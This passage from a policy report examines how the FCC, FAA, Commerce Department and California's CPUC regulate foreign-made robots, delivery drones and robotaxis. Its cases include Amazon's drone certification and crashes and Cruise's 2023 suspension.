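Intel's exemption differs from these approvals, although press coverage has grouped them together. Intel needed the FCC's permission to alter an existing robot, rather than the Department of War's clearance for a new one. In October 2026, the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology allowed hardware changes to a robotics product that the FCC had authorised before the July listing. *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, described this as the first waiver of its kind for a robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identified the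 recipient as Intel and the products as foreign-made factory robots.

Software updates raised the same difficulty earlier. Rules the FCC adopted in October 2025 barred manufacturers from making certain changes, including software updates, to covered equipment after authorization. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* explained that the rules could have left devices less secure by blocking patches. The FCC waived the restriction for drones and routers. On the day it listed robots, it also waived the restriction for them until at least 1 January 2029.

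The waiver covers updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems. It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that teaches a humanoid robot a new task. For robots that improve mainly through new software, that question could matter more than the ban on new models.

### The evidence of danger

In the passages the FCC quoted from the robot determination, the agencies warned that attackers could use a robot's network connection to manipulate its data or movements. They also warned that hostile governments could use robots to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer" the machines.

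These risks are real. In 2024 hackers took over robot vacuums made by Ecovacs, a Chinese company, in several American cities and shouted insults at their owners through the speakers. In September 2025 security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots. Someone nearby could use the flaw to take full control of a robot, which could then attack other robots within Bluetooth range.

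But these incidents support security testing at least as well as they support a rule about origin. Both involved ordinary security flaws, which an American manufacturer could also introduce. Mandatory independent testing might have caught the Unitree flaw before the robots went on sale, but a robot built in Ohio could have the same flaw and still meet the Buy American standard.

The better argument for an origin rule is that a manufacturer can change a robot's software at any time after testing, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. No test before sale can show that a company will refuse an order to send a malicious update five years later. A Chinese supplier's origin is therefore relevant to a risk that engineers cannot easily measure.

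That argument is much weaker for robots from Germany, Japan or South Korea, which the listing treats the same way. The determination also relied on supply-chain risk, the danger that the United States will depend on foreign factories for machines it needs. That risk could justify a broader rule, but it has little to do with whether a particular robot is secure.

The listing also leaves much of the immediate danger in place, because retailers may keep selling already authorised models, including any with undiscovered flaws. The FCC said the listing does not affect purchases by federal agencies either, although separate procurement rules may restrict them.

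### Older models and DJI's challenge

The FCC has also begun to restrict models it had already authorised. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure for stopping their import and marketing, but not their use. On 26 June 2026 it applied the procedure to equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier, such as Huawei's. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described this as closing a loophole.

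Drones were not part of that decision because the FCC did not list them until December 2025. On 17 July 2026 it proposed to stop the import and marketing of certain authorised drones and drone components, as well as the equipment covered by Section 1709. It issued another request for comments on 10 August. The proposal could hurt DJI, the world's largest drone maker, more than the original listing, which left its existing models on sale.

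DJI has challenged the FCC's listing, but companies in its position face a long process to get a ruling. The bureau that maintains the list acts on authority delegated by the FCC's commissioners. Goel and colleagues report that the FCC has argued in litigation that companies must ask the commissioners to review a listing before they go to court. FCC rules also generally bar a company from raising arguments with the commissioners that it did not first raise with the bureau. Companies have little chance to do that when the bureau lists a product a day after receiving the determination, with no comment period. By March 2026 the FCC was considering a petition for reconsideration and an application for review of its expanded list. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) urged it to reject both, citing the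 dangers of DJI and Autel drones.

In a separate case, a federal appeals court on 14 August 2026 ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The lower court had relied only on unclassified material to conclude that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that it does. The ruling does not affect the Covered List, but it shows how hard it is to review a security decision when the government keeps its reasons secret. The same difficulty could arise with an FCC listing if the government's evidence is classified.

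### For and against the listings

Supporters of the robot listing want the United States to act before foreign robots become common. One supporter, a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, compares these robots with the Chinese equipment that became embedded in American telecommunications networks. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because Congress first provided $1.9 billion to help small network operators remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and later had to add about $3 billion. Keeping foreign robots out of factories and homes now would probably cost less than removing them in ten years.

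The foundation calls the listing primarily a security measure, but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. This protection may help a new industry grow, but it also reduces the competition that would push American companies to make their robots cheaper and better. The listing does not require these companies to make their robots safer in return.

FDD believes the FCC should go further. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), FDD's comment to the agency, argues that listed firms remain in the American market because their products are part of long-standing supply chains. Their continued presence helps explain the move from listing named companies to listing whole categories. A listed company can sell through a partner or under another brand, and the FCC has investigated alleged sales of rebranded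 equipment. A factory's location is harder to disguise, although a company can still misstate where its components come from.

Critics accept that some foreign equipment is dangerous but object to the breadth of the rules. *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), published that September by the Disruptive Competition Project, warned that the rules could have significant consequences for American supply chains, consumers and innovation. The project is run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Some of the burden will fall on American companies, because a robotics start-up that designs its machines in California and builds them in Taiwan counts as a foreign producer, just as Unitree does. Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reported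 that Chinese manufacturers were also assessing whether the rules would block their future products.

The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), writing in a personal capacity about the router listing of March 2026, argued that the FCC had dealt with Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 in a more deliberate and targeted way, and that the result was more likely to survive in court. Holland & Knight's lawyers consider the new listings hard to overturn. Both could be right, because the FCC's procedures can delay a court's decision for a long time, but a hurried and very broad listing may still be difficult to defend once judges examine it. The ban stays in force in the meantime, so delay favours the government.

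### Commerce's rule on cars

The robot definition leaves out connected vehicles because the Commerce Department already has a rule for them. In January 2025 the department restricted passenger vehicles that use certain software or hardware linked to China or Russia. The software includes automated driving systems and programs that connect a car to outside networks. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027, and most hardware restrictions begin with model year 2030.

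Commerce's car rule also restricts products by origin, but the test is who controls the supplier rather than where the product is built. A car built in South Korea with Korean driving software can be sold in the United States, while a new robot built there needs an exemption. An American-built car cannot use driving software from a company under Chinese control, but an American-built robot may be able to run a Chinese AI model. If the main fear is that a hostile government could take over a machine through its software, the car rule is better targeted.

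The car rule also took longer to make. Commerce asked for public comments in March 2024, published a proposal that September and took comments again before it finished the rule. That gave carmakers a chance to explain how their supply chains worked and the department time to narrow its approach. Drone and robot makers had no such opportunity before the FCC's listings took effect. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes the router listing as a sign that the administration was beginning to use the Covered List in place of the Commerce powers behind the car rule.

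Commerce does not test how well cars drive, and the Department of War does not test how well robots walk. Commerce would ban Chinese driving software even if it had an excellent safety record, and would allow American software with a poor one, at least until NHTSA found a defect and the manufacturer had to recall the cars.

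## Delivery drones: the FAA and the airspace

Unlike the agencies behind the Covered List, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a strong safety mandate. But that mandate covers aircraft and airspace, and the FAA wrote most of its rules assuming a pilot would be on board. Companies that wanted to deliver parcels by drone had to ask for exemptions, so the FAA ended up deciding when autonomous delivery could begin in the United States.

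The FAA regulates delivery drones but not wheeled delivery robots on the pavement, because federal law treats almost anything that people build to fly as an aircraft. Raphael Pirker, a drone pilot, disputed this after the FAA fined him $10,000 for a 2011 flight over the University of Virginia. A judge threw out the fine in March 2014, but that November the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears such appeals as well as investigating accidents, ruled that even a small drone was an aircraft.

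The FAA's power over drones was partly deliberate. The agency's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* notes that Congress told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace. But the FAA had to start from rules for crewed flight, and it took more than a decade to propose general rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight.

### The permissions a delivery company needed

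Some of the old rules made no sense for a drone. Pilots must carry the aircraft's papers on board, keep 20 or 30 minutes of reserve fuel, and generally stay at least 500 feet above the ground. A battery-powered machine that lowers parcels into gardens cannot meet all these requirements, so each company had to petition for exemptions and explain how it would stay safe without following the rules.

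In 2016 the FAA issued Part 107, a general rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Most commercial operators no longer had to petition the agency, but someone had to keep the drone in sight. The FAA can waive that requirement for an operator inspecting a pipeline, for example, but Part 107 bars it from doing so for a company paid to carry other people's goods. A delivery service cannot grow very large if someone has to watch every drone all the way to the customer.

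Delivery companies therefore applied for air carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter and small commuter airlines. The FAA reviews an applicant's manuals, training and maintenance, and its inspectors watch the company operate. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, received the first such certificate for drones in April 2019. Zipline, which had been delivering blood by drone in Rwanda since October 2016, received one in June 2022.

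The aircraft needed approval too. The manufacturer could seek a type certificate, which is the FAA's usual approval of an aircraft design, or the operator could request an exemption under a law that lets some drones fly without the usual airworthiness certificate. The FAA also had to review the environmental effects of each proposed delivery area.

### Amazon's wait

Jeff Bezos announced Amazon's drone project on television in December 2013 and suggested that deliveries might begin in four or five years. Deliveries in the United States began nine years after the announcement.

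| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Amazon asks to test drones outdoors | |
| April 2015 | FAA grants the exemption | 9 months |
| Summer 2019 | Amazon seeks exemptions to operate as an air carrier | About 4 years |
| August 2020 | FAA certifies Amazon as an air carrier | About 1 year |
| December 2022 | First deliveries to American customers | 2 years 4 months |
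| May 2024 | FAA allows flights beyond visual line of sight in Texas | 1 year 5 months |

The FAA clearly caused some of the early delay. In March 2015, shortly before it granted the exemption, it approved tests of a single Amazon prototype. Five days later Paul Misener, an Amazon vice-president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had already abandoned that model for newer designs, which it was testing abroad. Amazon made its first customer delivery near Cambridge, England, in December 2016.

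The FAA is harder to blame for the longest gaps. Amazon spent the four years after 2015 redesigning its drone, which was still unreliable after the FAA certified the company as a carrier. In June 2021 a test drone lost power over Oregon, fell about 160 feet and started a brush fire. Wing, under the same regulator, began deliveries in Virginia six months after it received its certificate. Its drones weigh about a tenth as much as Amazon's and do less damage when they fall, which probably made approval easier.

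To get the May 2024 permission, Amazon had to submit paperwork and also fly its drone near aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched to see whether it avoided them. In this case, the FAA examined an autonomous decision before letting the company rely on it.

### Noise

Federal environmental law required the FAA to study a delivery site's likely effects, including noise, before it could authorise flights there, usually with a public comment period. This review was separate from the question of how well the drones flew.

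The FAA measures aircraft noise as an average over 24 hours, with a penalty for flights at night. It generally considers an increase significant if a project adds at least 1.5 decibels and leaves homes at 65 decibels or more. Suppose one drone passing a house makes as much noise in total as one second of sound at 75 decibels. A hundred daytime flights would multiply the sound energy by 100, which adds 20 decibels, but averaging it over the 86,400 seconds in a day subtracts about 49, leaving an average of about 46 decibels. Reaching 65 would take about 8,600 such flights a day past the same house.

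A drone service can easily pass this test and still annoy the neighbours. In July 2024 the mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the FAA to oppose Amazon's plan to increase its flights there from 200 a day to 469. Amazon later decided to leave the city when its lease ended in 2025. The FAA's review gave residents a formal way to complain, though the complaints probably mattered more to Amazon than the decibel limit did. Residents of a Detroit suburb also complained about noise after a drone crashed there in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026).

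### What the FAA tests

The FAA's published criteria for Wingcopter's delivery drone illustrate what the agency examines when a manufacturer seeks a type certificate. The Federal Register (2022) describes a 53-pound aircraft that would rely on "high levels of automation", with one pilot supervising up to 20 aircraft. The FAA used much the same criteria for several other delivery drones.

The manufacturer has to fly the drone repeatedly across the conditions it will work in, without a failure that makes it crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or land outside a planned recovery zone. The manufacturer also has to show what happens after likely faults, such as a lost control link. It must test any software that could affect safety, track changes to that software and record defects. However, the manufacturer has to show that the drone can detect and avoid other aircraft and obstacles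 only if it wants the FAA to approve that ability.

Flight testing suits modern software fairly well, because inspectors can see whether the aircraft stays in the air without understanding every line of code. But it provides little evidence about rare failures. If a drone flies 3,000 hours without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. A large delivery fleet could fly that many hours in a day. The result also applies only to the software version tested.

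For crewed aircraft, the FAA relies more on checking how engineers developed the software. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether that approach could cope with AI in airliners and air traffic control. It concluded that the FAA probably needed no new legal powers, since it can already regulate any technology on board an aircraft, but that the agency's methods were poorly suited to AI. Those methods call for "repeatable and deterministic results" and for engineers to trace the software back to its requirements, which is difficult with a system that learned its behaviour from data. They also don't account for the quality of that data, although a model that learned from poor examples could behave dangerously in flight.

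Corrigan and colleagues also doubted that the FAA employed the experts needed to update these methods. They did not study drones, but a drone's vision software raises the same difficulty, and no pilot is on board to notice a mistake.

### Crashes near the ground

In December 2024 two of Amazon's newer MK30 drones crashed during tests in light rain in Oregon. NTSB records indicate that bad readings from a laser sensor caused the software to register a landing and cut the motors roughly 200 feet up. A recent software update had made the sensor more prone to such errors, and Amazon had removed a switch that an earlier model used to detect contact with the ground. Amazon disputed that the switch would have prevented the crashes. It paused deliveries in January 2025 because of concerns about altitude readings and resumed about two months later with FAA-approved changes.

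Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025. The next month, another clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away after a delivery.

A similar accident happened in Huntington Woods, Michigan, almost exactly a year later, on 20 November 2026. An MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo, then struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* adds that the drone landed on a neighbour's roof and got tangled in power lines, and that Amazon reported no injuries. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the customer, Jim Brennan, who had seen the danger coming, as saying "It's going to come up under that wire."

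Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and NTSB are investigating, so the cause is not yet certain. But the resemblance to Waco suggests that the drone still had trouble with thin wires after a year of flying and incident reports. The FAA has long experience of keeping aircraft apart, but much less of the last few metres of a delivery, because crewed aeroplanes rarely take off from back gardens.

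### Part 108: when no pilot flies

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most of the individual waivers and exemptions with standing rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly at or below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their loads. Operators would still need FAA approval for each area where they fly. They could fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

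Under Part 107, a licensed remote pilot is responsible for each flight. The proposed Part 108 would make the company responsible. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, while a flight coordinator would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Pilot Institute, a training company, explains that one coordinator could monitor several drones, with only limited control over them, because automation would do the flying.

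Smaller operations would need only a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. For package delivery, the proposal limits permit holders to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each. Amazon's MK30 drone weighs about 80 pounds, so the company would need an operating certificate. The certificate involves a fuller FAA review, a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

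The proposal would require drone software to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their positions. The software would also have to cope with a lost control link, which Commercial UAV News describes as "a design requirement" and no longer an emergency procedure. Outside companies could supply software services that keep drones apart, but Crowell & Moring notes that they would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service. Manufacturers would have to keep test data and records of design changes.

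The fact sheet mentions no separate test for machine-learned software and no check on training data. Its detect-and-avoid requirement applies to other aircraft, so a cable over a garden would fall under the operator's general duty to identify hazards.

The FAA would also give up some control over design. Drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Instead, manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards set by industry bodies, and the FAA would accept the results. This should be much faster, and industry engineers may know more about drones than FAA staff do. But the CSET study warned that the FAA had supervised outside certifiers poorly in the past, and linked those lapses to safety incidents involving Boeing aircraft. Part 108 could repeat the mistake if the FAA accepts manufacturers' results without checking enough of them.

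### The fight over right of way

The most controversial part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their positions to give way to drones in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

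This reverses the usual expectation that the newcomer must avoid everyone else. A crop-duster pilot flying fast and low may have little chance of spotting a small drone in time. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) said many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. That would be safer but more expensive, because drones would need cameras, radar or microphones that can find aircraft sending no signal.

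The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still there on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. The FAA had also published the proposal nearly 11 months late, and it missed the early April 2026 deadline for a final rule that, according to DLA Piper (2025), an executive order had set.

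### Was the delay worth it?

The industry has good reason to complain. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the main American drone association, says the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" allowed some innovative uses but stopped companies from expanding them. Case-by-case approval also favours companies like Amazon and Alphabet, which can afford years of testing and specialist lawyers. A smaller company could run out of money while waiting for approval, and since December 2025 it has also had to work around the ban on new foreign-made drones. The delays may also have kept some people from getting medicine sooner, a harm that crash reports don't record.

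The FAA's demands probably did improve the drones. Amazon had to show inspectors that its drones could avoid other aircraft before it could fly them without observers, and it needed approval for its altitude changes in 2025. If companies had only had to announce that their drones were ready, Amazon might have started deliveries with the model that was still crashing in 2021. We can't be certain that the FAA's process made the difference, because Amazon had strong reasons of its own to keep an 80-pound drone from falling on a customer. But the benefits of that process are easy to identify, unlike those of the Covered List.

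The delay over Part 108 is harder to defend than the delay over Amazon's aircraft. Testing a particular drone can uncover a fault, while a late rule leaves companies working under the old exemptions, with no common standard and no clear route to one. The right-of-way dispute justified only some of the extra time.

Better data would help settle the argument. Without Amazon's flight hours, nobody can calculate a crash rate from its known crashes or tell whether its record is good or poor. Part 108 would require operators to report each drone's total hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control and property damage above $500. The fact sheet does not commit the FAA to publishing those reports.

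## Robotaxis: California's utility regulator

A drone delivery company needs the FAA's approval both to fly and to carry goods for money. California splits the equivalent decisions about driverless cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), better known for regulating electricity and gas companies, decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

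### Two permits for one car

The DMV has a safety mandate, because state law requires it to adopt the rules needed for autonomous vehicles to operate safely. It approves each company's operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself. It can suspend a permit if it finds the cars unsafe.

The CPUC has authority over robotaxis because they carry passengers. It licenses charter-party carriers, such as limousine firms, under a law that covers anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation. A company that used the same driverless cars to deliver groceries would need approval only from the DMV.

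| What the company wants to do | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Test a driverless car without passengers | Driverless testing | None |
| Give the public free driverless rides | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot |
| Charge for driverless rides | Deployment | Driverless deployment |

A company can therefore develop a robotaxi without the CPUC's fare permit, but it cannot run a robotaxi business.

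Unlike the FCC in the lawnmower case, the CPUC has a safety duty. The law on charter-party carriers aims to promote "carrier and public safety". For driverless cars, the CPUC carries out that duty mainly through a Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company explains how riders will find the right car, reach staff during the trip and get help if someone threatens them. The company must also explain how it will handle complaints and serve disabled passengers. The CPUC checks that the plan is complete and reasonable, but does not test the car's driving.

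The CPUC chose this approach in November 2020, when it created the two programmes that allow fares. It announced them as a way to offer safe passenger service (CPUC 2020). It set goals, including passenger safety, but required no minimum level of performance from companies. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected at the time that companies would be able to charge fares regardless of how well they met those goals.

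### The applications and the city's evidence

In December 2022 Waymo and Cruise, a rival mostly owned by General Motors, asked the CPUC for wider permission to charge for rides. Waymo had no permit for paid driverless rides. Cruise had received California's first in June 2022, for a fleet of 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and now wanted to extend the service to the whole city at all hours.

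Both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) pointed out. If the CPUC had refused to let them charge fares, those cars could have stayed on the streets, but a larger fleet would have been much harder to pay for. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was talking about thousands of cars.

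The city's case was mostly about cars that stopped where they should not. Callers to 911 had reported 92 separate unplanned stops between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. The city described Cruise cars that blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, and ran over a fire hose. By August the Fire Department had released 55 reports of driverless cars getting in its way, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that the cars were "not ready for prime time".

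San Francisco wanted the CPUC to restrict robotaxis rather than ban them, by letting fleets grow in steps, keeping paid driverless rides out of downtown and peak hours, and publishing data on stops before each expansion.

### What the crash data could show

The companies pointed to their crash records. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), Cruise had reported five collisions under its fare permit, none of which injured anyone. Waymo's reports to NHTSA showed no injuries in California from collisions that happened while nobody was in the driver's seat.

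San Francisco did its own analysis, which included cars with safety drivers, and concluded that both companies seemed to have more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It had six months of data, covering about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo. The CPUC replied in its resolution on Waymo, *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), that this was far too little driving to compare with a national average, especially without adjusting for the type of road.

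The CPUC was right about the statistics. The city seems to have counted two injury crashes for Waymo, or about one per million miles, which is roughly twice the national rate. But with only two crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.8 per million miles, so Waymo could have been much safer than human drivers or much worse. In one crash, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, and in the other, Waymo said its car had touched nothing.

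The same arithmetic weakens the CPUC's own finding that both companies had "a good safety record". A short period without injuries proves little either.

Crash data also missed most of what worried the city. A car that stops in front of a fire engine can cause a death without hitting anyone. The CPUC agreed that such incidents were hazardous, but it called the city's examples "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its decision. It had never required companies to report unplanned stops in the detail the city wanted, so 911 calls and firefighters' reports were the best evidence available. It was unfair to fault the city for lacking systematic data that only the CPUC or another regulator could make the companies provide.

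### How the commissioners saw their authority

Cruise argued that the city had brought its complaints to the wrong agency, because the DMV was responsible for how well the cars drove and the city itself could ticket non-moving violations. The CPUC largely agreed. It said that because the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability, the CPUC would not narrow the area and hours the DMV had approved or limit the number of cars. CPUC staff also decided that the city's objections did not count as a proper protest, partly because they would reopen the 2020 decision.

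But much of this limit was the CPUC's own choice. State law lets it do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to supervise carriers, and under both resolutions it could modify, suspend or revoke the permits. It could probably have limited paid rides near fire stations, for example, without evaluating the cars' software. The commissioners could have changed the policy they were applying, though doing so properly would have taken a new rulemaking and more time.

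On 10 August 2023, the commissioners approved both requests by three votes to one. Genevieve Shiroma voted no and Karen Douglas was absent. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the vote followed six and a half hours of public comment. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted yes but acknowledged that the commission lacked the data to compare the cars with human drivers. Consumer Watchdog (2023), a campaign group, said Reynolds should have stood aside. It also reported that Commissioner Darcie Houck had noted that the DMV could still revoke a permit if something went wrong.

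San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that Waymo had met the requirements in the CPUC's earlier decision. The ruling means the CPUC was allowed to grant the permit, but not that it had to do so without conditions.

### The October crash

Within a week, on 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine answering a call. Within a day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The CPUC had just declined to set this kind of limit.

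On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to show the video rather than describe what happened, that a poor internet connection had interrupted playback, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

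On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. This automatically suspended Cruise's fare permit from the CPUC, because a 2020 CPUC decision suspends a company's fare permit whenever the DMV suspends its permit to drive.

Cruise had also told CPUC staff about the crash by telephone on 3 October without mentioning the dragging, and it did not send them the full video until 19 October. The CPUC opened a case over that omission, with a possible penalty of about $1.5 million. Cruise settled the case in June 2024 by paying $112,500 and promising more data on collisions and stalled cars. It also paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. All these penalties were for Cruise's disclosures to regulators rather than for the dragging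 itself. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California.

### Did the second permit add scrutiny?

One view of this history is that two agencies are better than one because the second may catch what the first misses, while another is that each can assume the other is dealing with the danger.

The CPUC clearly relied on the DMV. It cited the DMV's authority when it refused to limit fleets and when it rejected a suggestion that the cars receive digital alerts about hazards. It also relied on cities to enforce traffic law, although police could not yet ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. There is much less evidence that the DMV relied on the CPUC. The DMV cut Cruise's fleet and suspended its permits without waiting for the commission, and it had the full video six days before the commission did.

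A stricter CPUC decision in August probably would not have prevented the October crash either, because Cruise could have kept running free rides and test drives on the same streets. Finding the fault would have required testing what the car did after hitting a person, and a Passenger Safety Plan does not involve such a test.

The CPUC gathered evidence that others lacked. Its public process led San Francisco to compile a record of unplanned stops. NHTSA's crash reports do not cover a car that blocks a street without being involved in a crash. The process also let outsiders read and challenge the companies' safety plans. The CPUC required quarterly reports on the paid service as well, although the companies claimed some of the data was confidential and the public received redacted versions.

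In November 2024 the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* required companies to report more detail on incidents and stoppages, and changed the reporting rules for pilot programmes. The commission had needed this data in August 2023, when it voted on the expansion. Its staff had proposed the changes in May 2023, so the commissioners could have waited for the new reports or approved the expansion in stages while companies began to provide them.

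So the second permit added scrutiny mainly of the passenger service and the effects on the city, and little of the driving. The CPUC did not use its best local evidence when it set the permits' terms.

### Waymo's expansion

Staff, rather than the commissioners, have approved Waymo's largest later expansions. In January 2024 Waymo asked to charge for rides in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, and staff agreed six weeks later. The CPUC (2024) explained that staff may handle such requests when they need only decide "as a technical matter" whether earlier decisions already allow the expansion.

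The next request took longer. After the DMV approved a much larger area in 2025, Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. On 14 August the CPUC (2026) approved both the expansion and a new vehicle, the Ojai, again by a staff letter. According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the approval covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo planned to begin with San Diego.

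The CPUC took six and a half months to approve Waymo's updated Passenger Safety Plan. During that time, Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in areas where the DMV already considered its cars fit to drive. That is a long time to review a plan about passengers. The review was also too narrow to establish how often the cars will stop in the way of San Diego's fire department.

### Tesla's permit

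Tesla instead obtained an ordinary charter-party permit from the CPUC in March 2025, which covers rides with a human driver. That summer it began offering rides in the Bay Area with an employee behind the wheel, supervising software that did much of the driving. California does not count such a car as autonomous, because a person must monitor it, so the CPUC's reporting rules for autonomous vehicles did not apply to these rides. The permit does not let Tesla remove the driver, which would also require permission from the DMV.

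The CPUC is aware of the gap. The new rulemaking it opened that August includes driver-assistance systems and personally owned autonomous cars among its subjects (CPUC, 2025).

### New rules in 2026

The first results of that rulemaking are mostly procedural. Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposal of September 2026, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), addresses what happens after the DMV lets a suspended company drive again, a question that Cruise's suspension had raised. A 2018 CPUC decision required the commission to determine that resuming service was safe, while a 2020 decision mentioned only the DMV. Under the proposal, the company would have to show CPUC staff that it had fixed the problem. Staff could then restore the permit themselves or refer hard cases to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted much tighter limits on what staff could restore alone.

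This would make the CPUC a little less dependent on the DMV, because it would ask for its own evidence of the repair. But the proposal would not change the main division of labour. For a new type of vehicle in a pilot programme, staff would have to approve the company's submission once it was complete.

The proposal also covers old equipment rules of the kind that gave Zoox trouble with NHTSA. Charter-party carriers must put their vehicles through a 19-point inspection that includes windscreen wipers, mirrors, the speedometer and the driver's seat adjustment. Zoox's cars have none of these, so the company needed exemptions from the CPUC as well. Under Baker's proposal, companies would no longer need an exemption for missing equipment that no other law requires.

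Tesla opposed publishing the conditions in which its cars may drive, calling them trade secrets. The proposal would still publish the basic conditions, including a map, hours, weather and speeds, and would do so for more of the CPUC's programmes. Local officials could then at least see what the state had allowed on their streets.

The September text also allowed driverless pilot services at airports, with the airport's written permission and an approval notice from CPUC staff. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reported in December that the commissioners had voted 5–0 to allow airport service and had dropped the CPUC's own approval step. If that is right, the final rule relies on airports even more than the proposal did.

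Many local officials still want their own permitting power. The CPUC refused in 2023 to give cities any of its authority. Ride-hail drivers and public employees rallied for local permitting power outside the CPUC's meeting on 29 October, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

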